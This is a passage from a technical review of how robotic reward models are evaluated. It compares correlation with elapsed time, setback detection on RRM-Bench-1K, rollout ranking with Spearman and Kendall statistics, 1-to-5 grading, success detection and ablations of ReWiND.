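The first two videos end in success, so they could appear in a demo alignment test, and the clock would score higher than an accurate model on both. The other two are failures, so the test leaves them out. But the clock is most harmful on these two, because it finishes at 1 when the correct final value is 0.1 or 0.

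A score that only tracks elapsed time also cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *UR-VC* that if a policy learns from the change in score over H frames, labelling each frame t of a T-frame video as t/T gives every action the same credit, H/T. In a ten-frame video with H = 2, lifting the cup and dropping it both receive 0.2.

One study corrected the labels on 150 recordings of a robot flattening and folding cloth. For each frame, its method finds similar-looking frames in other recordings and averages the fraction of the recording that had elapsed at each one. If a grasp slips and the cloth wrinkles again, the corrected label can fall. By this estimate, progress dropped over the following 1.7 seconds or so at 13.4% of frames, yet the corrected labels still had a correlation of 0.98 with time. Some of that agreement is built in, because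 the method only matches frames whose original labels differ by at most 0.3.

### A benchmark of real setbacks

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* introduces RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark built to test how reward models behave when progress does not follow elapsed time. It has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot, three single-arm and two dual-arm. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures are ones that policies actually make. Many of the videos are different camera views of the same attempt, and some pair the same attempt with a narrower instruction. The paper's figures imply fewer than 220 separate attempts, and the precision of the results depends more on that number than on the number of videos.

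For each task, the team wrote what earns credit and when the robot should lose it. Annotators then marked the completions, failed tries, losses and recoveries in each attempt, and a set of rules turned these events into a score over time. In one attempt, a robot putting books back on a shelf sweeps the shelf and a shelved book off the table, and the score drops to zero. A second score, which keeps credit for actions already completed, ends at 0.25.

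Four groups of videos, called contrast suites, each separate the thing that deserves credit from a cue that usually goes with it.

| Suite | What it separates | Example of a hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | Motion and its result | The robot presses a switch that doesn't flip |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | A successful action and the correct one | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket |
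| Persistence/Reversal | A result that lasts and one later lost | The robot knocks over the shelf |
| Visibility | What happened and what the camera shows | A wrist camera misses an object going into a drawer |

The main test samples each video once a second. Whenever the annotated score changes, the model's score should move in the same direction. There are 17,381 such changes, of which 1,702 are falls. Results for each direction are given as F1, which combines precision P (the share of predicted falls that are real, for example) with recall R (the share of real falls that the model catches):

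$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators: 19 built for robots, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and a model called Jev that chooses among fixed answers. They also included two controls that do not use the video's content. One returns the fraction of the video that has elapsed, and the other always answers "rising". In the direction test, the two controls give the same answer because elapsed time never falls.

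### Rising is easy and falling is hard

In the next table, VOC is the Pearson correlation between a model's scores and time on successful attempts. The general-purpose models saw all of a video's sampled frames in order. The share of changes that are rises determines the clock's rising F1.

| Model | VOC | Rising F1 | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.895 | 0.354 |
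| Flora | 0.915 | 0.829 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.740 | 0.366 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.893 | 0.214 |
| PRIMO-R1 | 0.828 | 0.703 | 0.154 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.410 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.919 | 0.272 |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.459 | 0.783 | 0.235 |
| TOPReward on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.379 | 0.693 | 0.182 |

The clock has the highest VOC and a higher rising F1 than all of these models. Even the average of the two F1 scores overstates its performance, because about nine in ten changes are rises. The clock's average is 0.474, which is higher than those of nine of the 18 robot evaluators tested with a single camera.

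Robometer has an F1 of 0.214 for detecting falls in progress. It caught 26% of the falls, and only 18% of the falls it predicted were real, compared with about 10% for random guessing. RoboReward mostly fails by missing changes. Its five-level grade stays the same through 73% of them. Most of the other robot evaluators fluctuate, and the median one predicts a fall at a quarter of the moments when the task is advancing.

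VOC is somewhat related to how well a model detects setbacks. Across the 18 robot evaluators, VOC and falling F1 have a rank correlation of 0.38. In 52 of the 153 possible pairs, the model with the higher VOC has the lower falling F1, so choosing by VOC would pick the better detector of falls about two times in three. Across the seven general-purpose models, the rank correlation is 0.71, but that is a small sample.

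About half of the falls (863) come at the end of a failed try, where the labels are debatable. The rules give temporary credit while the robot is trying and withdraw it if the try fails. A model that gave no credit until the robot had the object would miss both the rise and the fall, so some of the low scores probably reflect this convention.

An earlier test with different labels found a smaller gap. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment*, had people mark whole stretches of video as rising or falling. They smoothed the models' continuous scores and ignored predictions near the boundaries. Robometer's F1 was 0.87 for rising and 0.50 for falling, while the best F1 of any model was 0.92 for rising and 0.63 for falling. Both tests found the weakness, but its size depends heavily on how it is measured.

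Liang and colleagues also tested directly whether the models track elapsed time. On 131 attempts that either had a setback or ended incomplete, they compared each model's correlation with elapsed time to its correlation with the annotated score. For 17 of the 27 models, the correlation with time was higher on most attempts. It was higher on 75% of attempts for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But the median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every model, so the result suggests a slight tendency to track elapsed time and does not prove that the models ignore the video.

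### A wrong placement looks like progress

Models detect some setbacks much more reliably than others. After a drop or a failed release, every general-purpose model predicted a fall more often than it did overall, by 10 to 36 percentage points. After the robot put something in the wrong place, the increase was at most 4 points. When the general-purpose models scored all frames in order, they detected at most 6% of these falls.

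A dropped object looks like a mistake whatever the instruction, but a product lowered neatly into the wrong basket looks like success unless the model checks which basket the instruction named. In one such video, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full progress after the robot released the product. Robometer was one of the better models on these mistakes, predicting a fall in progress at a rate 19 points above its usual rate, but no robot evaluator detected more than half of these falls. The benchmark contains only 54 of them, so small differences between models mean little.

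Robometer also did well when the robot undid something it had already achieved. It detected 55% of these falls, compared with 15% for VLAC-Cut, which has the best falling F1 of the single-camera robot evaluators. However, the 66 falls come from only seven attempts. In the video with the toppled shelf, scores from five of the nine models shown dropped to 0.05 or below, but those from PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut finished higher than before and Flora's stayed near 0.5. All three models have a much higher VOC than an early version of Robo-Dopamine (0.324), whose score did drop.

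Strong models also make errors when a robot's motion has no effect. In another video, a robot goes through the motions of watering a plant without watering it. Claude Opus 5.5 and five other models gave the same or a higher score afterwards, and only three gave a lower one.

### Good final scores and missed setbacks

A model can miss most setbacks and still judge finished attempts well. RoboReward has the lowest falling F1 of all the robot evaluators, yet 93% of the attempts in the top tenth by its final score are complete. The figure is 100% for Robometer and would be 47% for a random selection.

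This makes sense because judging the end of a video requires recognising the final state, while following setbacks requires noticing each change as it happens. VLAC-Cut has the opposite profile. It gave half of the 34 failed attempts from the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites a final score at least as high as the median for completed attempts at the same task. Robometer did so for 9% of them and Flora for 3%.

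Liang and colleagues argue that a reward model used to choose among finished attempts, or to filter them for training data, only needs to rank them correctly. If a policy is trained on the score at every step, the score must fall when the robot loses progress, because the policy will learn to do whatever earns reward. A model that only tracks elapsed time can't even rank finished attempts, since it gives them all the same final score. Testing it on attempts of different quality reveals this immediately.

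How well a model detects falls also depends on how the tester queries it. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two neighbouring frames at a time, it detected 36% of falls, and 33% of the falls it predicted were real. When it scored the whole sequence, it detected 24% of falls, but 74% of the falls it predicted were real. Comparing neighbouring frames would suit an alarm that a person can check, while scoring the whole sequence would suit a filter that should rarely discard good work.

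Some falls are invisible from the chosen camera, and none of the 27 evaluators has a way to indicate that the view is insufficient. When comparing pairs of frames from 22 videos that showed nothing relevant to the task, six of the seven general-purpose models still predicted progress for 55% to 99% of the changes. Adding other cameras helped the models that have separate inputs for them. All four versions of Robo-Dopamine improved, partly because their inputs for different views no longer received the same picture.

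### The drop and the rebound around a retry

Besides computing VOC on clean successes, *Beyond Monotonic Progress* tests retries separately. Its method, ReTVL, learns from recordings in which a person has marked the moment each correction begins. At that moment, the score should be lower than shortly before, when the mistake had not yet done its damage, and lower than shortly after, when the correction has started to work. The training compares pairs of moments h⁺ and h⁻, where h⁺ should score higher:

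$$\mathcal{L}=-w\,\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{V(h^+)-V(h^-)}{0.1}\right)$$

V is the model's score, σ is the logistic function, and w gives less weight to moments further from the retry. With w = 1, the loss for scores of 0.6 and 0.5 is 0.31 if they are in the right order and 1.31 if they are in the wrong order. Away from retries, the model still trains on t/T.

The test uses 20 held-out recordings for each of four real-robot tasks. It compares the score at the start of a correction with its average over the second before and the second after. It also counts how many retries come with a marked drop in the score. The values in the clock's row of the table follow from these definitions.

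| Model | VOC | Retries with a marked drop | Higher before the retry | Higher after the retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 72% | 30% | 85% |
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 61% | 33% | 92% |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 87% | 74% | 97% |

Robometer has the highest VOC of the real models and is closest to the clock in every column except the last. A clock would score perfectly in that column because its output always rises, so a rise after the retry is weak evidence that a model detected the recovery. The test becomes informative when the score must also fall before the retry.

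VOC can also favour the worse of two versions of a reward model. When the team replaced the pairwise comparisons used in training with t/T labels that dipped around each retry, VOC rose from 0.987 to 0.994, but the share of retries with a higher score beforehand fell from 74% to 49%.

The better scores also led to a better policy. The team used RECAP-Value and ReTVL to weight the parts of a mixed set of demonstrations that a policy learned to imitate. The two models' VOCs differ by only 0.002, but the policy succeeded in 63% of trials with RECAP-Value and 80% with ReTVL, compared with 41% for plain imitation. Each method had 80 trials, enough to suggest that the difference is real but not to measure it precisely.

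ReTVL trained on 30 annotated recordings of each task in the test, an advantage it would not have on an unseen task. Marking the retries took under a minute per recording on average, so annotation is a quick way to improve results on a known task, but the test gives little evidence about a new one. The annotations also exclude failed corrections, collisions and grasping the wrong object, so the test covers only mistakes that the robot goes on to fix.

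### Correlating with a target that can fall

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the correlation but replaces elapsed time with a target that falls during mistakes. Its ReSTEP dataset has 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. All end in success, and 263 contain mistakes such as empty grasps and drops.

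Each stage of a task has a fixed share of the total progress, and the target normally rises in a straight line through the stage. During a mistake of L frames, it falls each frame by

$$\beta=\min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{v}{L}\right)$$

where α is the rate at which it was rising and v is its value when the mistake began. Suppose the target has reached 0.4, was rising by 0.02 per frame, and the mistake lasts 10 frames. It falls to 0.2, then rises more steeply so that it still reaches the end of the stage on time. The rule is reasonable, but nobody measured how much progress the robot really lost.

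With this target, an accurate model is no longer penalised for reporting a setback, but the clock still scores well. Correlation is symmetric, so in the earlier example of a robot that drops an object and retries, the clock has a correlation of 0.91 with the accurate scores. Its correlation with *UR-VC*'s corrected labels would be about 0.98. A short setback has little effect on the correlation over a whole video, however good the labels are.

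Most of the test recordings contain no mistakes, which further reduces the effect of mistakes on the average scores. Only one of the 196 parcel recordings contains a mistake, so the parcel test is nearly the same as the ordinary test on clean demonstrations. On the parcels, the team's model REMORA has a rank correlation of 0.999 with the target, and SARM, an earlier model that also uses task stages, has 0.988. Of the 120 bottle recordings, 25 contain a mistake. On these 120, SARM has the higher correlation (0.978 against 0.959), but REMORA has the slightly smaller average error (0.033 against 0.035). Separate results for the annotated mistakes would be more useful than either average, and the dataset has the labels to produce them.

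### What the correlation is good for

The clock argument applies only to high scores. On a clean successful demonstration, a model whose output has no relation to time isn't following the task. This check requires no failed attempts or frame labels. *TimeRewarder* (2025) uses VOC this way on held-out expert videos, on the grounds that a good reward should keep rising when the objects start in new places or the robot takes a different path.

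*ViVa* (2026) shows that VOC can identify bad models but can't reliably rank good ones. On shirt folding, box packing and paper sorting, models that score only occasional frames had low or negative correlations, and their curves failed to track the tasks. Two models trained on every frame did much better, but whichever of the two had the higher correlation didn't reliably respond better to annotated milestones and errors.

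Correlation with time also helps catch set-up mistakes. If a model's correlation halves on the same recordings, as TOPReward's did with a chat template, the prompt or the frames are probably wrong.

High scores are stronger evidence when the model receives frames one at a time or in random order, though a cue such as the arm returning to rest can still mislead it.

For other models, a tester can play each successful demonstration both forwards and backwards. In reverse, an accurate score falls as the robot undoes the task, while a score that only tracks elapsed time keeps rising. *RoboValue* includes this test and shows a model's score rising on reversed video. The test needs no failed attempts either, but it is less convincing for models trained on reversed video, such as ReWiND.

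## Ranking failed, near-miss and successful rollouts

Rollout ranking tests whether a reward model gives higher scores to a policy's better attempts at the same task. It compares real failures, near misses and successes, rather than using a demonstration played backwards as a stand-in for a failure.

Demonstrations can't test this ranking because they all end in success. Yet a policy at the start of training fails almost every time, so most of the scores it learns from are for failures.

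### How ReWiND builds the test

For each of the 17 unseen Meta-World tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy from scratch with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and took attempts from different points in its training. They sorted these into failures, near-successes (the robot came close to the goal state but did not reach it) and successes. Each task has two attempts of each kind, for a total of 102. The test uses only simulated attempts, and failures are easy to collect in simulation.

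The main measure is Spearman's ρ between the model's ranking of the three classes and the correct ranking. If failures average 0.1, near-successes 0.5 and successes 0.9, the ranking is perfect and ρ is 1. With three classes and no ties, the formula for ρ reduces to

$$\rho = 1-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{3} d_i^2$$

where d_i is the difference between a class's rank and its correct rank. Only four values are possible.

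| Order, from lowest score to highest | Σd² | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, near miss, success | 0 | 1 |
| Near miss, failure, success | 2 | 0.5 |
| Failure, success, near miss | 2 | 0.5 |
| Success, failure, near miss | 6 | −0.5 |
| Near miss, success, failure | 6 | −0.5 |
| Success, near miss, failure | 8 | −1 |

ReWiND's average over the 17 tasks is 0.82, which corresponds to a total of 14. That total could come from 11 perfect orderings and six with one adjacent swap, or from 15 perfect orderings and two at −0.5. The second case would be worse for anyone training a policy on one of those two tasks, because the model would either score success lowest or failure highest.

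This arithmetic assumes that ρ is computed for each task on the class averages, as the paper's example suggests. The published numbers support this, because every average ρ for this test, including those for altered versions of ReWiND, equals a multiple of 0.5/17 rounded to two decimal places. Only about a third of two-decimal numbers fit that pattern.

The other measure is the average reward gap. It averages the difference between success and near-success with the difference between near-success and failure. Writing S, N and F for the three scores,

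$$\frac{(S-N)+(N-F)}{2}=\frac{S-F}{2}$$

The near-miss score cancels out of the gap. A model that scores failed, near-miss and successful rollouts 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 has the same gap of 0.4 as one that scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, although the second model doesn't distinguish near misses from successes.

| Model | Rank correlation | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| ReWiND without Open X-Embodiment | 0.76 | 0.39 |
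| LIV-FT | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| GVL | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| RoboCLIP | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| VLC | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| LIV | −0.32 | −0.16 |

In every row, the gap is within 0.06 of half the rank correlation. Rescaling each task's three scores to run from 0 to 1 would produce roughly this pattern, so the gap probably adds little to the ranking here.

ReWiND clearly ranks the attempts best, but the scores in the lower half of the table are mostly noise. A model that ordered the classes at random would have an average between about −0.34 and 0.34 in 95% of such tests, and GVL, RoboCLIP, VLC and LIV all fall in that range. VLC's −0.18 therefore doesn't show that it ranks attempts backwards, but it gives no sign that VLC ranks them correctly either. That is striking because VLC has the highest rank correlation with time (0.62) among ReWiND's competitors.

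The Open X-Embodiment data matter less here than they did for demo alignment. Removing them lowers the average from 0.82 to 0.76, equivalent to two more adjacent swaps in total across the 17 tasks.

### A coin toss between near misses and successes

ReWiND's average ρ of 0.82 is not good evidence that it can distinguish near misses from successes. A model that always scored failures lowest but ordered near misses and successes at random would have an expected average of 0.75, because half its orderings would be perfect (ρ = 1) and half would have one adjacent swap (ρ = 0.5). With 17 tasks, it would average 0.82 or more about one time in six.

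ReWiND may well rank rollouts better than chance, but the test is too small, and its average too coarse, to show it. Reporting the number of tasks in which successful rollouts ranked above near-successful ones would need no new recordings and would help a lot, since that comparison is the difficult one.

### Comparing attempts one pair at a time

Averaging the two attempts in each class can also hide mistakes. Suppose a model gives these scores:

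| Class | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Near miss | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Success | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.70 |

The averages are in the right order, so ρ is 1. But one failure scores above a near miss and a success, and one near miss scores above a success.

Kendall's tau-a counts these errors:

$$\tau_a=\frac{C-D}{P}$$

C is the number of pairs of attempts that the reward model puts in the right order, D is the number it puts in the wrong order, and P is the number of pairs compared. If the model ties two attempts, the pair adds to P but not to C or D. P excludes pairs of attempts of the same quality because they have no right order. In the example, nine of the 12 pairs are right and three are wrong, so tau-a is (9 − 3)/12 = 0.5.

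Liang and colleagues test Robometer on RBM-EVAL-OOD, their set of new recordings of failed, suboptimal and successful attempts. They calculate tau-a by comparing each attempt's final score with those of other attempts at the same task, then average it over the six parts of the set.

| Model | Average tau-a | Lowest part | Highest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
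| RoboReward 4B | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| GVL on GPT-5 mini | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.31 |
| TOPReward on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.13 | −0.29 | 0.53 |
| ReWiND, retrained on Robometer's data | 0.01 | −0.17 | 0.34 |

(Robometer's main results table gives 0.64, while the text beside it says 0.66. The appendix has both 0.643 and 0.655.)

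Robometer's lead is fairly consistent, although it only ties with the two RoboReward models on one of the Franka parts. Some of these figures are based on very little data. The part with the tie, for example, has only 24 attempts at four tasks. If each task has two attempts of each quality, there are 48 pairs to compare, which fits the fact that every score in that part is a multiple of 1/48. Robometer's 0.625 is 30/48, or 39 pairs right and nine wrong if no pairs were tied.

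Without ties, an overall tau-a of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order. RoboReward's scores are harder to convert because its five-grade scale produces many ties. Its tau-a of 0.50 could mean 75% right and 25% wrong, or 60% right, 10% wrong and 30% tied. The second case would probably be safer for training a policy, because the model would give the worse attempt a higher reward less often. Tau-a is the same in both cases because a tie counts as zero, which is also the average for a random guess.

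ReWiND's 0.82 and Robometer's 0.64 are on different scales (ρ and tau-a), so they don't show that ReWiND ranks better. Swapping two adjacent classes out of three gives a ρ of 0.5 but a tau-a of 0.33. ReWiND also averages before ranking, which makes its test easier still. On both tests, a model can score well without being able to tell near misses from successes. With equal numbers of failures, near misses and successes, a model that ranked failures correctly but guessed between the other two classes would have an expected tau-a of 0.67, slightly above Robometer's average.

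### Who decides what a near miss is

The middle class, between failure and success, means something different in almost every test. In ReWiND, a near-success is an attempt that almost reached the goal state. In one of Robometer's examples of a suboptimal attempt, the robot carries a marker to a pen holder and drops it. Robometer's score rises as the robot approaches the holder and falls sharply after the drop, while RoboReward's stays high.

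Ranking rollouts by distance from the goal and by quality of execution can give opposite results. Suppose one robot smoothly pushes a block to just outside the target, while another knocks over a cup but gets its block into the target. By distance, the first attempt is a near miss and the second is a success, but someone who cares about the cup may prefer the first. A reward model can't match both rankings, and an instruction that mentions only the block doesn't specify which one to use.

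Some near misses also look the same as successes on camera. If the simulator defines success by distance, for example, a block just inside the boundary can look identical to one just outside it. A tester could exclude such pairs by asking people to rank the videos without seeing the simulator's labels, then keeping only the pairs on which they agree.

### Final, average and summed scores

Liang and colleagues rank attempts by final score, Zhang and colleagues by average reward, and *Position* by the sum of the rewards. Even a perfectly accurate progress model can pass with one and fail with another. Consider two ten-frame attempts at pressing a button:

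| Attempt | Scores | Final | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the button at the end | 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| Reaches the button quickly and hovers | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, then 0.8 seven times | 0.8 | 0.68 | 6.8 |

The successful rollout ranks first by final score, but the near miss ranks first by average and by sum. This case is realistic, as one of ReWiND's illustrations shows a failed attempt in which the arm gets stuck near the button.

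But final scores ignore everything before the last frame, so an attempt that broke something on the way can score the same as a clean one. If a policy is rewarded at every step, the wrong order in the last column is a reason for concern, not just a flaw in the test.

Video length makes sums even less reliable. ReWiND's Meta-World attempts end when the robot succeeds, so if the hovering robot stayed at 0.8 until the 128-step limit, its sum would be 101.2, compared with 5.5 for the robot that pressed the button in ten steps. During policy training, ReWiND's success bonus outweighs any such sum, but a ranking test that uses only the progress scores leaves the bonus out.

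A program that only counts frames can also separate failures from successes perfectly if all the failures run to the time limit and all the successes stop early. Liang and colleagues reduce both videos in each training comparison to eight frames so that Robometer can't learn to use length as a sign of quality. A tester can do the same, though sampling a fixed number of frames may miss a brief mistake.

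Liang and colleagues also turned off TOPReward's rescaling for the ranking test, because rescaling would give most attempts, good or bad, a final score close to 1.

### Agreement with people on real attempts

*Position* replaces the three classes with human scores from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run undisclosed policies on real robots and score each attempt from 0 to 100. For each pair of attempts at the same task with different human scores, the test checks whether the reward model's summed rewards put them in the same order as the human scores. A tie in the summed rewards counts as an error.

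The three models tested were ReWiND (trained on Open X-Embodiment), GVL (running on GPT-5) and Robo-Dopamine. Their rankings matched people's on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking and placing, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools. If there are no ties, the tool-use figures correspond to a tau-a between 0.04 and 0.24.

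In one recording, a robot has to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate, but some miss the plate. The scores from GVL and ReWiND keep rising during the spill. The cup tilts and the nuts leave it much as they would in a successful pour, and only where they land shows the mistake.

*Position* plausibly attributes such errors to a shortage of failures in training data, but the decline from picking to tool use may have other causes. People's scores for tool use may be closer together, which would make that category harder for any judge because a pair scored 40 and 45 counts as much as one scored 0 and 100. Some disagreements may also come from summing rewards over videos of different lengths.

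The paper's GVL experiment is more direct evidence that failures help. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference, but adding videos of those failures improved accuracy by about 8% on picking, placing, pushing and pulling. For pouring and tool use, GVL improved by about 10% when the examples also included a reward for every frame. To get these rewards, the team sampled ten sets of scores from GVL for a pair of attempts and kept one that agreed with the human preference.

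These examples came from the same tasks as the test. The improvement therefore suggests that they help when someone has already recorded a task's typical failures, but it is much weaker evidence that they help on an unseen task.

### Grading attempts from 1 to 5

Ranking shows that one attempt is better than another without showing whether either is any good. RoboRewardBench, the test set that Lee and colleagues built for RoboReward, instead asks for a grade:

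| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the goal has changed |
| 2 | A small, insufficient change towards the goal |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement is unmet |
| 5 | Every requirement is met |

The result is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one. A model with a lower error can still rank attempts less accurately. Suppose the correct grades for a failure, a near miss and a success are 2, 4 and 5. A model that grades them 1, 3 and 4 has an error of 1 but ranks them correctly. A model that grades them 2, 5 and 4 has an error of 0.67 but ranks the near miss above the success.

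On the benchmark's 2,831 examples, RoboReward 8B has the lowest error of the 22 models (0.665), followed by GPT-5 mini (0.691), GPT-5 (0.811) and RoboReward 4B (0.845). On the 1,000 examples that are real policy attempts from RoboArena, RoboReward 8B still has the lowest error of these four (0.768), but RoboReward 4B (0.806) moves ahead of GPT-5 mini (0.862) and GPT-5 (1.028).

Models that grade rollouts better don't always rank them better. RoboReward 8B grades better than the 4B model but ranks slightly worse on Robometer's recordings. GPT-5 mini comes second at grading, yet its tau-a is only 0.20 when it runs inside GVL. Liang and colleagues attribute the larger models' better results on RoboRewardBench to its five fixed grades and its focus on the end of the video. GVL also shuffles the frames, which makes the task harder for GPT-5 mini.

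One clear advantage of grades is that a 4 is supposed to mean the same thing for every task, but accuracy varies a lot between data sources. RoboReward 8B's error on one set of recordings of two-armed robots is 1.394, about twice its overall average. The benchmark may also be easier than ordinary use, because people checked each proposed grade and discarded the example if the grade wasn't justified, which probably removed many of the attempts that are hardest to grade.

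### Success or failure

A still simpler test is to have the model judge only whether an attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests 13 models this way on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model classifies correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

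| Model | Balanced accuracy | Contact-rich assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (reasoning version) | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The top general-purpose models in the table beat the specialists. All of these models are at least a generation behind the strongest available in late 2026, so 0.77 is unlikely to be the current limit. The pattern of errors will probably change less than the exact figures. The models do well when the outcome depends on which object moved and poorly when it depends on contact, such as whether a peg is fully seated in its hole. When the video is ambiguous, they tend to answer "success". Longer reasoning didn't fix this, and wrong answers tended to come with more reasoning than correct ones.

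Part of the difficulty is seeing the evidence. Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797 when it first picked out the region needed to judge the outcome and then judged a video cropped to that region. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

A reward model can rank attempts much better than chance yet barely beat chance at detecting success, as RoboReward did. On 120 attempts from Robometer's recordings, its balanced accuracy was 0.53 (chance is 0.5). On Robometer's ranking test, which draws on the same collection, its tau-a was 0.47 (chance is 0). The samples and procedures differ, but a model could easily produce both results by scoring failures a little below successes but still too high to count as failures. On a source containing only failures, RoboReward called every attempt a success.

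A reward model can rank outcomes correctly within each task and still give scores that are not comparable across tasks. For example, a model might give 0.4 to a near miss and 0.6 to a success at opening a drawer, but 0.7 and 0.9 to the same outcomes at pressing a button. It ranks the outcomes correctly in both tasks, but any cut-off low enough to accept the success at the drawer also accepts the near miss at the button. Zhang and colleagues found that the range of ReWiND's scores varied between unseen tasks and concluded that a fixed threshold would not work as a success detector. Robometer avoids relying on a progress threshold by predicting success separately.

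When rollouts are divided into successes and failures, AUROC is a useful summary. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half, and it equals (tau-a + 1)/2 when both are computed over the same pairs. Computing AUROC separately for each task tests ranking within that task, while pooling all the tasks also tests whether their scores share a scale. In the drawer and button example, AUROC is 1 for each task but 0.75 for the pool, because the near miss on the button task scores higher than the success on the drawer task.

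Navasardyan and colleagues also question Robometer's outcome labels, whose origin they describe as undocumented because they found no account of how the labels were verified. Robometer's ranking results depend on labels from the same collection, and a mislabelled attempt can make a correct ranking look like an error.

### Failures that are too easy

A ranking test is harder when the failed attempts look more like the successful ones. A policy trained from scratch starts by moving more or less at random, so some of ReWiND's failed attempts may never come near the object. A model could score these below the successes just by detecting whether the gripper reached the right part of the table.

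The policies that ReWiND is meant to train have already learned from demonstrations of other tasks, so they are more likely to approach an object sensibly and then fumble the grasp, or to carry out a familiar task instead of the new one, than to move at random. Wrong-object failures are particularly hard to judge because the motion itself can be flawless. A reward model might separate random motion from success very well and still give these policies poor guidance.

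Artificial failures can also be easy to detect because the method of making them leaves traces. FailBench includes failures made by editing successful recordings from BridgeData, a collection of robot demonstrations. The failure detector Guardian scores 0.85 on this set, which its own developers created, and beats Gemini 3 Flash. On PhAIL, where the failures come from a policy running on a real Franka arm, Guardian scores 0.50 and Gemini 0.89. The two sets also differ in other ways, but a test on the edited recordings alone would have favoured Guardian, which did much worse than Gemini on the Franka.

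A reward model also ranks rollouts much better when it has trained on failures from the same collection. On RoboFAC, a collection of robot failures and corrections from 53 scenes, Liang and colleagues measured a tau-a of 0.44 for Robometer as released and 0.80 after further training on RoboFAC. The lower figure is the relevant one for an unseen task.

A harder test would collect attempts from the policy before the reward model is used to train it, and match each failure with a success that looks as similar as possible until the moment that decides the outcome. But a policy facing an unseen task may have no successes yet. A person would then have to control the robot to produce them, and the reward model could rank the attempts correctly just by detecting differences between human and policy motion.

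## When one measure improves and another worsens

Reward models differ in size, training data and much else, so comparing them can't show why one has good demo alignment but poor rollout ranking. An ablation is more informative because researchers retrain the same model with one component removed or changed, then repeat the tests. In ablations of ReWiND and Robometer, some changes barely affect alignment but greatly affect ranking, and a few improve one while worsening the other.

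### Six versions of ReWiND

Zhang and colleagues tested ReWiND and five altered versions on the 17 unseen Meta-World tasks. Both measures in the table are averages of Spearman's ρ. The last column is the ranking average multiplied by 17, so putting two adjacent classes of attempt in the wrong order on one task lowers it by 0.5.

| Version | Demo alignment | Rollout ranking | Ranking total |
|---|---|---|---|
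| Original | 0.79 | 0.82 | 14 |
| Position code on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 | 12 |
| No Meta-World demonstrations | 0.77 | 0.18 | 3 |
| No video rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 | 9.5 |
| No generated instructions | 0.66 | 0.62 | 10.5 |
| No Open X-Embodiment data | 0.64 | 0.76 | 13 |

Across the six versions, alignment and ranking have a rank correlation of 0.09. In eight of the 15 possible pairs, the version with better alignment is worse at ranking, so choosing by alignment would be about as good as choosing at random.

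The two measures are on different scales, so a loss of 0.1 in one may not be equivalent to the same loss in the other. Comparing two ablations on each measure avoids this problem. Removing the Open X-Embodiment data lowers alignment more than removing video rewinding does (0.15 against 0.10), but lowers ranking much less (0.06 against 0.26). If both tests measured the same property, the same removal should do more harm on both, apart from noise.

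The results could be quite noisy. The table gives one number per version, with no spread across repeated training runs. It also covers only six variants of one small model, so the results may not hold for reward models in general.

### Why only the first frame has a position code

ReWiND adds a position code, a learned vector, to only the first of the 16 frames that the network receives. If every frame had a code, the network could "cheat", as Zhang and colleagues put it, by predicting the target from a frame's position alone. The eighth frame of an ordinary training video, for example, always has a target of 0.5, whatever it shows.

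The first-frame code probably only makes it harder for the model to treat elapsed time as progress, although Liang and colleagues write in their survey of robotic reward models that the code prevents this. The score at each frame draws on all the frames so far. If the network averages them evenly, the first frame's code makes up about a fifth of the average at frame 5 and a tenth at frame 10. In principle, the network could learn to count frames from this shrinking share.

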